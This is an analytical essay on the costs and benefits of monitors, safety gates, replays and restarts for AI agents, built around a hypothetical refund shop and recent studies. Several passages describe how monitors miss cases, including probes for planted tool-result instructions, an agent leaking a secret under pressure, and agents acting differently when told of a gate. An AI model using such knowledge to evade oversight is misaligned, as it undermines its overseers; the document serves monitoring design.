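The case most likely to be wrong is the least useful to replay, because the re-run will probably repeat the mistake. The long investigation comes first if the number of replays is limited, but drops to third if running time is limited, because the shop should then rank cases by net benefit per unit of time. The shop can estimate running time by adapting the cost formula from Xia and colleagues.

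Experiments with handoffs, in which another agent takes over partway through a task, also show that risk alone is a poor guide. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored agents' runs to earlier points and tried each available option from there. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent could continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, a handoff was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. The two kinds of case were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them.

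Calibrating a confidence score helps an operator set a threshold from known costs, but it doesn't identify which cases a replay would fix. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average loss from choosing the wrong option stayed at 0.318. Platt scaling changes the scores without changing how the cases rank, so a threshold can still only select the same groups of cases.

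Training the monitor on a different target helped much more. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues trained it to predict the value of a handoff instead of the chance of failure, with the same inputs and the same type of model, the average loss fell from 0.51 to 0.09. But these gains may not carry over to replay audits, because a re-run by the same model is closer to having the model check its own answer than to handing off to an expert. On two reasoning benchmarks where the intervention was such a self-check, a controller trained on the results of interventions reduced the loss by only 0.02 to 0.03.

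### When false alarms cost more than failures

A false alarm does little harm here because the shop keeps the original result while the re-runs take place. It does much more harm if it discards work that was going well. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this harm with simulated robot arms. They studied restarts rather than replay audits, so when a monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped, someone reset the scene and a new attempt began.

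Cost was measured in resets, with time weighted so that a typical successful attempt cost 0.1 resets. In one of the two main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed, each after running to the 220-step limit. A monitor that watched for a lack of progress caught 87.9% of these failures, on average at step 133.

A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so catching it early saves only the remaining 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs a reset plus a new attempt, minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken. This comes to about 1.24 resets. The false-alarm rate at which the monitor breaks even is the odds of failure, times the share of failures caught, times the saving from each catch, divided by the cost of a false alarm:

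(0.137/0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1.01%.

The monitor raised false alarms on 7.25% of successful attempts. Acting on its alarms required 0.0835 more resets per completed task than never intervening, an increase of about 28%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 0.029 to 0.139 resets per completed task.

These figures imply a break-even failure probability of 93%, compared with 2.3% for the shop. Acting on the monitor's alarms lost money even though about 66% of them were real, compared with 25% of the shop's. Across the two main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successes.

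Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried choosing thresholds that directly minimised cost. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the cheapest threshold on the validation data produced no alarms on new data, and none of the eight was reliably cheaper than never intervening. However, the result depends on the failure rate. One monitor saved money in some tests with a weakened robot, including one where 34% of attempts failed.

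These results come from simulation, where every failure was a timeout and the researchers chose the penalties. The monitor still produced a net loss when they counted a typical successful attempt as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. But early stops would be more valuable on a real robot that could break something by continuing.

### Capping the false-alarm rate

An operator who doesn't know how bad an error would be can instead choose a maximum false-alarm rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for monitors that check a model's output as it appears. A second model gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

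To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of outputs that someone has already labelled safe or unsafe. For each possible threshold, the operator measures R, the share of the n safe outputs that would have raised an alarm. To cap the rate at ε, the operator picks the threshold that raises the most alarms while still satisfying

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 200 safe outputs and a cap of 5%, the threshold can produce at most nine false alarms in the calibration set. The false-alarm rate on new outputs is then at most 5% on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A particular set may give a higher rate.

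A stricter method compares the cap with an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate instead of the observed rate, so the operator can be, say, 95% confident that the true rate is below the cap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a version of this bound that would allow only four false alarms among the 200 safe outputs. With fewer than 59 safe outputs, no threshold can meet a 5% cap at 95% confidence, even if none of the outputs raises an alarm.

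Both guarantees require future cases to resemble the calibration set. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would follow an instruction planted in a tool result. Thresholds set to cap false alarms at 10% produced them on 18.7 to 20.0% of new cases. Gao calculated about a 0.2% probability that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher, so the new cases probably differed from the calibration set.

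A cap also doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything. One of Gao's monitors ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time, but at the threshold for a 5% cap it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. How much a monitor catches depends heavily on the score it uses. Near a 30% cap, a specialised checking model let Schirmer and colleagues catch over 90% of wrong answers to maths problems, while a score based on the answering model's own token probabilities, which needs no extra model calls, caught only about half.

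A cap doesn't account for the cost of an error, so it will usually not give the cheapest threshold. The table shows the daily saving, before the cost of the monitor, for three sizes of loss at each of the shop's three settings, which have false-positive rates of 20%, 5% and 1%.

| Loss per error | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$353 | $283 | $347 |
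| $40 | $3,067 | $3,163 | $2,507 |
| $100 | $9,907 | $8,923 | $6,827 |

A 5% cap is the best of the three when an error costs $40. At $100 it is too strict and gives up almost $1,000 a day, and at $10 it is too loose. The robot monitor also had a 5% target, which was too high even for a perfect detector.

A cap still makes sense when the limit is practical, such as how many alarms reviewers can handle or how many interruptions users will accept. But the operator should also calculate π*, even from a rough guess at the loss, to see whether the cap is far from the cheapest setting.

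### Alarms per action and per case

A monitor can raise a false alarm at any step of a case, so a low false-alarm rate per step can become a high one per case. If each of the n steps in a correct case has an independent probability p of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per step becomes 22.6% per case for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20.

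If the shop scored each step of its five-step refund cases and replayed the whole case after any alarm, a 5% false-alarm rate per step would make it replay about 2,200 correctly handled cases a day instead of 490. To get back to 5% per case, it would need a rate of about 1% per step.

In practice, alarms are not independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a monitor on conversations in which one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. The monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It scored each of the target agent's model calls before the call produced any output. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in harmless conversations. For the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in conversations where the agent never leaked.

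The conversations in which the agent kept the secret had a median of 23 scored calls. If alarms were independent, about 69% of these conversations would have had at least one alarm. Only 59% did, because alarms tended to cluster in the same conversations. Halting the agent at every alarm would still have stopped more than half of the conversations in which it kept the secret.

Raghav then chose a stricter threshold that flagged only about 5% of the harmless conversations, but it caught just 26% of the leaking ones. Raghav used the test conversations to pick this threshold and show the trade-off, which an operator can't do in advance. A threshold set on the probe's training conversations flagged 29% of the harmless conversations instead of about 5%.

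Whether to set the threshold per action or per case depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm sends one action to a reviewer, each alarm adds one action to review, so the operator should set the threshold per action. If it triggers a replay of the whole case, the operator should calibrate the threshold on the highest score in each case. Raghav suggests using both, with a lenient threshold for checking a single call and a strict one for halting the agent. The shop could similarly send a suspicious payment for a quick check and replay the whole case only when its highest score passes the strict threshold.

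### Testing a threshold on recorded runs

The choice of trigger can matter more than how often the operator inspects. In the audit of workplace agents by Zhang and colleagues, the original gate triggered 6.64 inspections per run, which detected 37.0% of unsafe runs. After tuning, the gate triggered about a third as many inspections, which detected almost twice as many unsafe runs. The tuning also changed the inspection prompt, so the improvement didn't come from the trigger alone.

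An operator can test some changes on old logs. The shop's monitor scores a case after the agent has finished, so a new threshold wouldn't change the original runs. To see what lowering the threshold to 0.4 would do, the shop only has to replay a sample of the 1,500 newly flagged cases. A sample of 300 would give a good estimate of how often cases the agent got right lead to needless reviews, but it would include only about six cases the agent got wrong, so the correction rate would remain uncertain.

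The test is harder when the monitor acts during the run, as with the safety gates that Zhao and colleagues studied. Their method, AGENT-RISK, starts with a log of runs in which the gate let everything through but the monitor scored every step. For each run and each proposed threshold, the operator does the following:

1. Find the first step whose score is above the threshold. If the scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 and the threshold is 0.94, it is the third step.
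2. If no score is above the threshold, use the logged outcome, because the new gate would have changed nothing.
3. If the new gate would end the run at that step, count the harm and cost up to then and treat the task as failed.
4. If the new gate would let the agent try again, restore the state saved just before that step, refuse the command and run the agent from there.

Only the last situation needs new model calls. The log must also record when any harm happened, since a gate can't prevent harm done at an earlier step. For one log of 300 runs, leaving out this timing raised the highest harm rate consistent with the log, at 95% confidence, from 6.4% to 15.9%.

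In a test with 1,200 runs of a coding agent, the new gate would have changed nothing in 715 runs and blocked a command in the other 485. From the log alone, Zhao and colleagues could only place the harm rate under the new gate between 2.3% and 42.2%. After re-running the 485 runs from the first blocked command, they estimated it at 2.9%. A live test of the gate gave 3.0%.

The re-runs took 4,004 agent calls, 30% of the 13,489 used by the live test. Producing the log took another 14,460 calls, bringing the method's total to 18,464, or 37% more than the live test. The method therefore saves calls only if the operator already has the log or uses it to test several gates. In the experiment with 7,200 logged runs and two gates, the log and the re-runs together took 66% as many calls as testing both gates live.

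Call counts also leave out the time and storage needed to save states. The two-gate experiment saved 16,456 snapshots, which took up 441 GB in total. Saving took about 3.1 seconds per snapshot, or roughly 14 hours altogether. Zhao and colleagues later worked out that 6,332 of the snapshots, taking up 173 GB, would have been enough to measure harm for any threshold in the range they considered.

The method also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the gate before it acts. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned a gate in the agent's instructions, the share of runs that the gate stopped rose by 7 percentage points. If the shop tells its agent that risky refunds will trigger a check, the shop needs new runs to set the threshold and can't rely on earlier logs.

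## Whether acting on the re-run improves the outcome

The break-even formulas use a correction rate r and a disruption rate d. Both depend on how the agent behaves on the re-run, which the monitor's accuracy doesn't measure. Even with an excellent monitor, re-runs can introduce more errors than they correct.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on interventions and restarts rather than replay audits. In most of these experiments, an alarm interrupts the run or causes it to be discarded, so the results indicate what happens when a second attempt replaces the first. An audit that only compares the two attempts would do less damage.

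### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In February 2026, researchers tested a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's next action and predicts whether the task will fail. It predicted failure very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed a threshold, the software either rolled the agent back to before the flagged action and let it choose again, or left the agent where it was and warned it that the action might lead to failure.

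The researchers tried this with three agents on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Agent's model | No intervention | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |

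With the same critic, rollback lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by 26 points and GLM-4.7's by less than 2. Nearly all the damage came from interventions at the first or second step, when the agent already had the right answer. On a question about which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, the agent without the critic immediately gave the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. With the critic, it started a search, which set off another alarm, and it used up its budget after 18 steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer on 46.1% of questions with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it.

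Tuning the critic's threshold didn't solve the problem. With Qwen-3-8B, the best of six thresholds gave 54%, still below the 57% without a critic. Intervening at random moments, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold, so most of the harm apparently came from interrupting the agent at all, regardless of timing.

The critic did help on ALFWorld, the household simulation, where its warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's completion rate on 202 tasks from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014). The agent rarely succeeded without the warnings, so there were few successful runs to disrupt.

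The researchers summarise this pattern in a condition. If a share π of tasks fails without the intervention, then the intervention recovers π·r of all tasks and disrupts (1 − π)·d. It raises the success rate only if

π > d / (r + d).

This is the earlier break-even formula for automatic replacement, with the replay cost set to zero and equal losses for both kinds of error. The rates in the next table come from HotPotQA and GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

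| Agent's model | r | d | d / (r + d) | Failure rate on HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 38% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 74% | 36% |

All three failure rates are too low for the intervention to help, which is consistent with the results. However, the individual rates may be unreliable. The published counts imply that GLM-4.7 succeeded in 28% of the pooled runs without a critic, but it scored 70% on one benchmark and 34% on the other, so the pooled rate should be between 34% and 70%.

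The r and d in this condition are also defined differently from those in the earlier formulas, which count only cases that the operator replays. Here the researchers divided by all failing tasks and all succeeding tasks, whether or not the critic raised an alarm, so their rates combine the monitor's performance with the effect of intervening.

We multiply each of the shop's replay rates by the share of cases the monitor flags. The monitor flags 80% of wrong decisions and replay corrects 60% of those, so r is 48%. The monitor also flags 5% of correct decisions, and replay disagrees with 5% of those, so d is 0.25% if a disagreement automatically reverses the decision. The condition then requires a failure rate above 0.5%, and the shop's is 2%. Without the monitor, r would be 60% and d would be 5%, so the failure rate would have to exceed 7.7%. Across 10,000 cases a day, automatic reversal with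 the monitor would correct 96 errors and create about 25, compared with 120 corrected and 490 created without it.

### What a pilot of 50 tasks can show

The researchers recommend a pilot before an operator switches on any intervention:

1. Run about 50 tasks with and without the intervention, under otherwise identical conditions.
2. Take the share that fail without it as π.
3. Take the share of those failures that succeed with it as r.
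4. Take the share of the successes that fail with it as d.
5. Use the intervention only if π exceeds d / (r + d) by a safety margin.

A 50-task pilot is large enough to detect severe harm. At the rates in the table, a HotPotQA pilot of that size would produce about 2 recoveries and 11 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1. For GLM-4.7, it would produce about 4 recoveries and 5 disruptions, a difference that chance could easily reverse.

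The shop can't use 50 random cases, because on average only one would be wrong. It should instead collect wrong and right cases separately, taking both from cases that raised an alarm. With 100 wrong cases, it could estimate an r of 60% to within about 10 percentage points, and with 400 right cases, a d of 5% to within about 2 points. The right cases need to have raised an alarm because such cases are probably more ambiguous than the average right case, so a re-run is more likely to change the decision.

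Comparing one run with the intervention against one run without it can also inflate both rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and the operator tests an intervention that does nothing. On average, half the tasks that failed without the intervention will succeed with it, and half the tasks that succeeded will fail, so r and d will both appear to be 50%. The estimated net effect is correctly zero, but both rates reflect random variation between runs rather than any effect of the intervention.

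### Why accuracy does not determine the gain

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show how the value of an alarm depends on what follows it. They consider one task with a run under way that succeeds with probability q if it continues. If the monitor raises an alarm, the operator discards the run and restarts from scratch with the remaining budget, and the restart succeeds with probability p. The monitor has a true-positive rate τ and a false-positive rate φ.

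An alarm can change the outcome in two ways. It gains a success when the run would have failed (probability 1 − q), the monitor flags it (τ) and the restart succeeds (p). It loses a success when the run would have succeeded (q), the monitor flags it anyway (φ) and the restart fails (1 − p). The change in the success rate is therefore

G = (1 − q)·τ·p − q·φ·(1 − p).

In the symbols used so far, the failure probability π is 1 − q, the correction rate r is p, and the disruption rate d is 1 − p. For a clean restart of a single task, r and d must add up to 1. If the agent rarely succeeds at the task, restarting after a failure will rarely correct it, and restarting after a success will usually replace it with a failure.

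In Jain and Vedam's example, half the runs would fail. The monitor flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes, so it is right 90% of the time. The formula becomes G = 0.5p − 0.05.

| Chance that the restart succeeds | Monitor's accuracy | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | −5 points |
| 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | +20 points |
| 80% | 90% | +35 points |

Rearranging the formula shows that a restart helps only if p is greater than the share of alarms that are false, qφ / ((1 − q)τ + qφ). That share is 10% in the example. About 75% of the shop's alarms are false, so if the original decision were discarded after every alarm, the new decision would have to be right more than about 75% of the time on the flagged cases to improve the outcome.

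If the alarms are no better than random, τ equals φ and the gain is the alarm rate multiplied by p − q. The gain is zero when a fresh run is as good as the old one. Some real checks are close to random. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, studied checks on agents that answer questions from a database. A check flags an answer when the agent's query conflicts with an ontology, a formal description of what the database contains, and the flag triggers one retry. On the protein database UniProt, flags from the official ontology were only marginally more precise than random flags. A retry after such a flag would be little better than a retry at random, unless the message about the conflict helps the agent.

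The formula assumes a single task. Across many tasks, the restart's result is not independent of the original's, because task difficulty affects both. Most failures come from hard tasks, which are more likely to fail again, so the agent's average success rate is a bad estimate of r. The shop's agent is right 98% of the time, but replay corrects only 60% of its errors.

### Restarts on 19 software tasks

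Jain and Vedam also ran a coding agent 194 times on 19 reported problems in SymPy, a mathematics library for Python. They tested the code after every action, so they knew when each run first solved its problem.

In the first 70 runs, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempted seven problems five times, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. From these records, the researchers calculated what would have happened if they had abandoned every unsolved attempt after 16 calls and spent the remaining 14 calls on a clean restart. The trigger was a fixed number of calls, so this tested restarting, not a trained monitor.

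The restart point was set at 16 calls because that worked best for Luna, whose success rate rose from 82.86% to 85.14%, a gain of 2.29 points. The same rule cut DeepSeek's success rate from 68.57% to 26.29%, a loss of 42.29 points. DeepSeek was slower, so many of its successes came after call 16, and the 14 calls left after a restart were seldom enough for it to finish the task.

Luna's gain came from a single attempt at one of the seven problems. That attempt had not solved the problem after 16 calls, while the other four attempts had each solved it in 9 calls or fewer, so a restart would probably have succeeded. The gain is 2.29%, which is the product of 1/7 (one problem in seven), 1/5 (one attempt in five) and 4/5 (the chance that a restart succeeds).

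The gain did not appear again in 60 further runs on 12 new problems. Luna solved seven of the problems in every attempt by call 15, so the restart never took effect. On the five harder problems, only one of 25 attempts succeeded, at call 23, and a restart would have discarded that attempt. Over all 19 problems, restarting lowered Luna's success rate by 0.21 points. Even a perfect monitor would not have helped on the new problems at the restart point, because Luna had already solved seven of them and restarting showed no sign of fixing its failures on the other five.

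A later experiment shows how an operator could mistake a change in how an agent fails for a repair. Luna made 20 attempts at four hard problems, and 18 ended because it made three invalid tool calls in a row. In another 20 attempts, the researchers responded to the third invalid call by clearing the conversation and letting the agent continue with its edited files. None of these attempts ended with that error, but they solved no problems, compared with one in the first 20, and cost 57% more.

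### A test that usually abstains

For a decision about one particular task, Jain and Vedam propose a test that recommends an action only when the evidence is strong. It works as follows:

1. Count how often the agent succeeded when it continued from a given point, and how often fresh attempts succeeded within the remaining budget.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each success probability, using an exact method called Clopper–Pearson.
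3. Recommend a restart if its whole interval lies above the one for continuing, and recommend continuing if the reverse is true.
4. Otherwise, abstain.

They applied the test to 130 of their runs at six points in each task, for 156 comparisons. To keep the chance of even one wrong recommendation below 5%, they allowed each interval an error probability of 0.05/312, or 0.016%. In 53 comparisons, no attempt was still running at the point being tested. The test abstained in the other 103.

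With five attempts per task, the procedure could only abstain. At this level of confidence, zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success probability as high as 85%, and five successes with one as low as 15%, so the intervals overlap even in the most extreme case. A recommendation would take 14 attempts on each side, with all failures on one and all successes on the other, or seven on each side if there were only one comparison. The 103 abstentions are therefore a result of the small number of attempts and are not evidence about whether restarts work.

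Answering more ordinary questions takes more data. To show that an action succeeds less than 10% of the time, an operator needs 42 attempts with no successes, or 90 if this is one of 156 comparisons. No shop will replay one refund 90 times, but it can pool thousands of similar refunds if it assumes they are similar enough for one answer to apply to all of them.

### Restarts that keep the earlier work

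A restart can do much better if it keeps some of the agent's earlier work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop coding agents that were likely to fail. They compared a cold restart, which begins from nothing, with one that offers the new run the old run's code edits but not the old conversation. The new run can inspect, apply or ignore the edits.

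They tested both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Without restarts, an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the tasks. At its most sensitive setting, the monitor stopped 38.8% of runs, 58.8% of which would have failed.

| | Cold restart | Restart with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped failures that then succeeded (r) | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Stopped successes that then failed (d) | 27.5% | 8.8% |
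| Break-even share of real alarms, d / (r + d) | 58% | 23% |
| Tasks solved | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

These rates cover only the stopped runs, so the break-even value applies to the share of alarms that are real. That share was 58.8%, barely enough for the cold restart to break even. In every 100 runs, the cold restart recovered about 4.6 failures and lost about 4.4 successes. With the same alarms, offering the edits recovered 6.6 failures and lost 1.4 successes.

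Each additional solved task required as many tokens as about eight ordinary runs. The result comes from one benchmark and one agent program, although two other models gained 3 to 4 points.

If the shop gives the re-run the original refusal and the reasons for it, the re-run may copy the mistake, so agreement between the two runs is weaker evidence for an audit that the refusal was correct. The shop could do a blind re-run first to look for a disagreement, and include the earlier work only in a later run meant to repair the case.

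### Subtracting what a second try achieves

When a changed run succeeds, the change may have had nothing to do with it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, separate the two with a paired placebo. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. When an agent failed a task, they asked another model to find the mistake and replace one action. They then did the following:

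1. Restore the simulation to the moment before the chosen action by repeating all the earlier actions, and check that every tool response matches the record byte for byte.
2. Carry out the replacement action, and let the original agent continue by itself. Do this five times.
3. Restore the same moment again, carry out the agent's own original action, and let it continue. Do this five times as well. These runs are the placebo.
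4. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

In one case, an agent calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries, issued the refunds and sent an email that failed the final check. Nine models proposed a corrected email. With seven of these emails, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five when it repeated its own action (the placebo), so each of the seven scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the last refund, one step earlier. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five for the placebo at that step, so this correction scored −60.

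Replaying from a random step with nothing changed succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without a placebo, an operator could credit a worthless diagnosis with fixing more than a quarter of failures. Replays with corrections from Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, succeeded 55.8% of the time. The placebo at the same steps accounted for 4.5 points of this, leaving a gain of 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

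Spontaneous recovery also depends on where the replay starts. The placebo succeeded 19% of the time at steps the models chose in the first quarter of a run, 2% of the time in the third quarter, and never at the final step. An operator therefore can't measure the placebo's success rate once at the start of a case and subtract it from the success rate of repairs at later steps.

Canale and Soulis selected failures that tend to recur. They kept a failed task only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and recovered in no more than 20% of unmodified replays from its first irreversible action. Of 124 clean failures, 62 met both criteria. The 51.3 points therefore apply to recurring errors, for which a plain re-run is least useful. Re-running alone would fix more of the other half, so a diagnosis would add less. A stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, had only three recurring failures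 in 210 first attempts, and it recovered from these in 60%, 80% and 80% of unmodified replays.

A re-run without guidance may also repair very little. Canale and Soulis note that *Repair or Resample?* found such re-runs repaired only 6.9% of failures. An agent can fail a long task in many ways, so a re-run that differs from a wrong original may still be wrong. A refund decision with only two possible answers is easier to repair, because changing a wrong answer makes it right.

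The placebo requires no annotation, but it doubles the number of replays, and results still vary widely between cases. Canale and Soulis calculate that an evaluator would need about 84 failed cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two diagnosing models, and about 337 for a 5-point difference. Adding cases helps more than adding replays per case, because scoring with three continuations instead of five changed a model's average by only 1.4 points.

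### Intervening before the damage

Canale and Soulis used the same method to test live supervision. A supervisor model monitored 87 recorded runs, 62 that had originally failed and 25 that had succeeded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and had no information about how the run would end. Each intervention carried a 5-point penalty for the interruption.

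The last column of the table applies the results to an agent that, like the shop's, fails 2% of the time. It includes the charges but leaves out the effects on successful runs, which were all below 1 point.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs | Interventions on successful runs | Net score in the test | Net score at 2% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 | +0.4 |
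| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 | +0.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 | −1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 | −0.1 |

All five supervisors did well in the test because 71% of the runs were going to fail. At a 2% failure rate, none gains half a point, and GPT-6 Luna loses a full point because the losses from its false alarms outweigh its gains. These false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 25 successful runs, but they matter more to the shop than the differences in the first column.

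The interventions hardly ever made a successful run fail, unlike the critic's on HotPotQA. One likely reason is that a supervisor had to supply a specific action, after which the agent carried on, while the critic only warned the agent that something might be wrong. The successful runs were also unusually robust, because the researchers kept only those that succeeded again in at least 80% of unmodified replays.

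A model can explain failures well but be less effective at preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a complete run and knew it had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points. On the same 62 runs, its live interventions gained only 30.6 points (p = 0.002 for the difference). It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document or order, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference.

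A replay audit happens after the run, so it resembles the diagnosis task more than live supervision. But the diagnosing models were told that every run had failed, whereas three quarters of the shop's alarms flag correct decisions. If the shop told a model that all 650 flagged cases were wrong, it would probably invent corrections for many of the 490 that were right.

### When to replace and when to review

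Letting both runs finish before choosing between them avoids the harm of an interruption. In the February experiments, running every HotPotQA question twice and always keeping the better answer would have raised the success rate by an estimated 7 to 11 points, compared with an estimated 4 to 8 points from intervening only on questions that the agent would otherwise get wrong.

To always keep the better answer, an operator needs a way to recognise it. On 19 questions that an agent got right in one run and wrong in another, the critic scored the right run higher in 9, no better than chance. The sample is tiny, but the result should discourage operators from assuming that a good monitor can also choose between two finished runs.

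The shop can let the re-run overrule the original or send each disagreement to a reviewer. The re-run disagrees with the original in 96 of the 160 real alarms and about 25 of the 490 false ones. Suppose the re-run is right in all 96, the reviewer makes no mistakes, and an error of either kind costs $40.

| Daily amount | Automatic replacement | Review of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 96 | 96 |
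| New errors | 24.5 | 0 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $482 |
| Saving before monitor and re-runs | $2,860 | $3,358 |

Review saves the shop about $500 a day. Review is worth paying for when the share of disagreements in which the original was right exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a new error. For the shop, that threshold is $4/$40, or 10%, and the actual share is 20%.

The share of disagreements in which the original result was right depends on the monitor's score. It was only 6% among cases that scored above 0.8, so replacing those results automatically is about $110 a day cheaper. Among cases that scored between 0.6 and 0.8, the share was 45%, and automatic replacement would be little better than choosing between the two results at random.

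Automatic replacement already gives the right result in 80% of the shop's disagreements, so a reviewer who costs $4 a case has to settle about 90% correctly to be worth paying for. The shop can check this with its first 200 disagreements, which take less than two days to collect and cost $800 to review. If a second person also examines the difficult ones, the shop will learn how often the original was right and how often the first reviewer was wrong.

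Replay also makes the reviewer's job less discouraging. Only 25% of the raw alarms are real, compared with 80% of those where the re-run disagrees with the original decision. Even 80% may be too low to hold a reviewer's attention. Orzechowski and colleagues cite a Google rule that automatic checks used in code review must keep effective false alarms below 10%, because developers stop trusting checks that are often wrong. If the shop's re-runs disagreed with 16% of right decisions instead of 5%, 45% of its reviews would be unnecessary.

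Some cases should go to a reviewer regardless of the averages. The calculation assumes that a wrong reversal costs $40, but cancelling a legitimate payment to a customer in difficulty could cost much more. The 10% limit falls as this loss rises, so at $400 the shop should review disagreements unless the original is right in less than 1% of them. In long tasks, an unmodified re-run is also a weak reason to replace the original, because both results can be wrong even when they differ.

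Carrying out a correction can also repeat an action that the original run already took. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested how agents respond to faults in requests that change something, such as a payment. Claude Sonnet 5 mishandled the fault in 77.5% of runs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 11.8%. In about a third of those runs, the agent's repeated request took effect a second time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents were more reliable when software checked the state of the outside system before allowing a retry.

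Identifiers that prevent duplicate payments help only if the agent uses the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid identifier and a second one that it should have ignored. The model reused the valid identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes, but the shop doesn't need to rely on a model for this. After the reviewer decides what the customer should receive, ordinary code can look up what the shop has already paid and send the difference.

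## Using replay together with other checks

With the monitor at its middle threshold, replay corrects 96 of the shop's 200 daily errors. The monitor misses another 40, and the re-runs fail to correct the 64 others that it flags. The shop needs other checks to find these 104 errors and to stop bad payments before they go out.

### What each check can find

The costs in this table are the shop's assumed prices, except for the model-based check before an action, which has a measured price.

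| Check | What it can find | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript or reasoning | Errors that show in the record of one run | Errors that look like correct work, and motives the agent didn't write down | About half a cent a case |
| Rule check before an action | Actions that break a known limit or go beyond the request | Mistakes that no rule covers, and wrong facts in the database | Almost nothing in ordinary code, or 0.3 to 0.4 cents a call with a model |
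| Human review | Poor judgement and unusual circumstances | Faults missing from the record, and errors a tired reviewer overlooks | $4 and six minutes |
| Triggered replay | Errors that vary between runs | Errors without an alarm, and errors that recur every time | $0.30, plus reviews of disagreements |
| Random audit | A sample of every kind of error, including those without an alarm | Most individual errors | The price of a replay or review, for few errors found |
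| Diagnosis after an incident | The step that caused a known failure | Failures that nobody reported | Many replays and hours of staff time, after the loss |

An error can pass several checks before one stops it. Suppose the agent misreads the policy and refuses a refund it should have paid. A rule that limits the size of refunds doesn't apply to refusals. The monitor may flag the case, but if the agent misreads the policy in every re-run, the runs agree and the replay clears it. Someone who knows the policy has to find the mistake. Of the roughly 530 alarms that the shop's re-runs clear each day, 64 (12%) are still errors. Reviewing all 530 would save money if reviewers recognised more than about 83% of those errors, but it would take 53 hours of reviewers' time a day.

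Replay and the other checks miss different errors. An address from another customer's record can pass the rules, the monitor and the reviewer, because the error is visible only when two runs are compared. A plausible mistake with a low risk score doesn't trigger a replay, so only a random audit is likely to find it before the customer complains.

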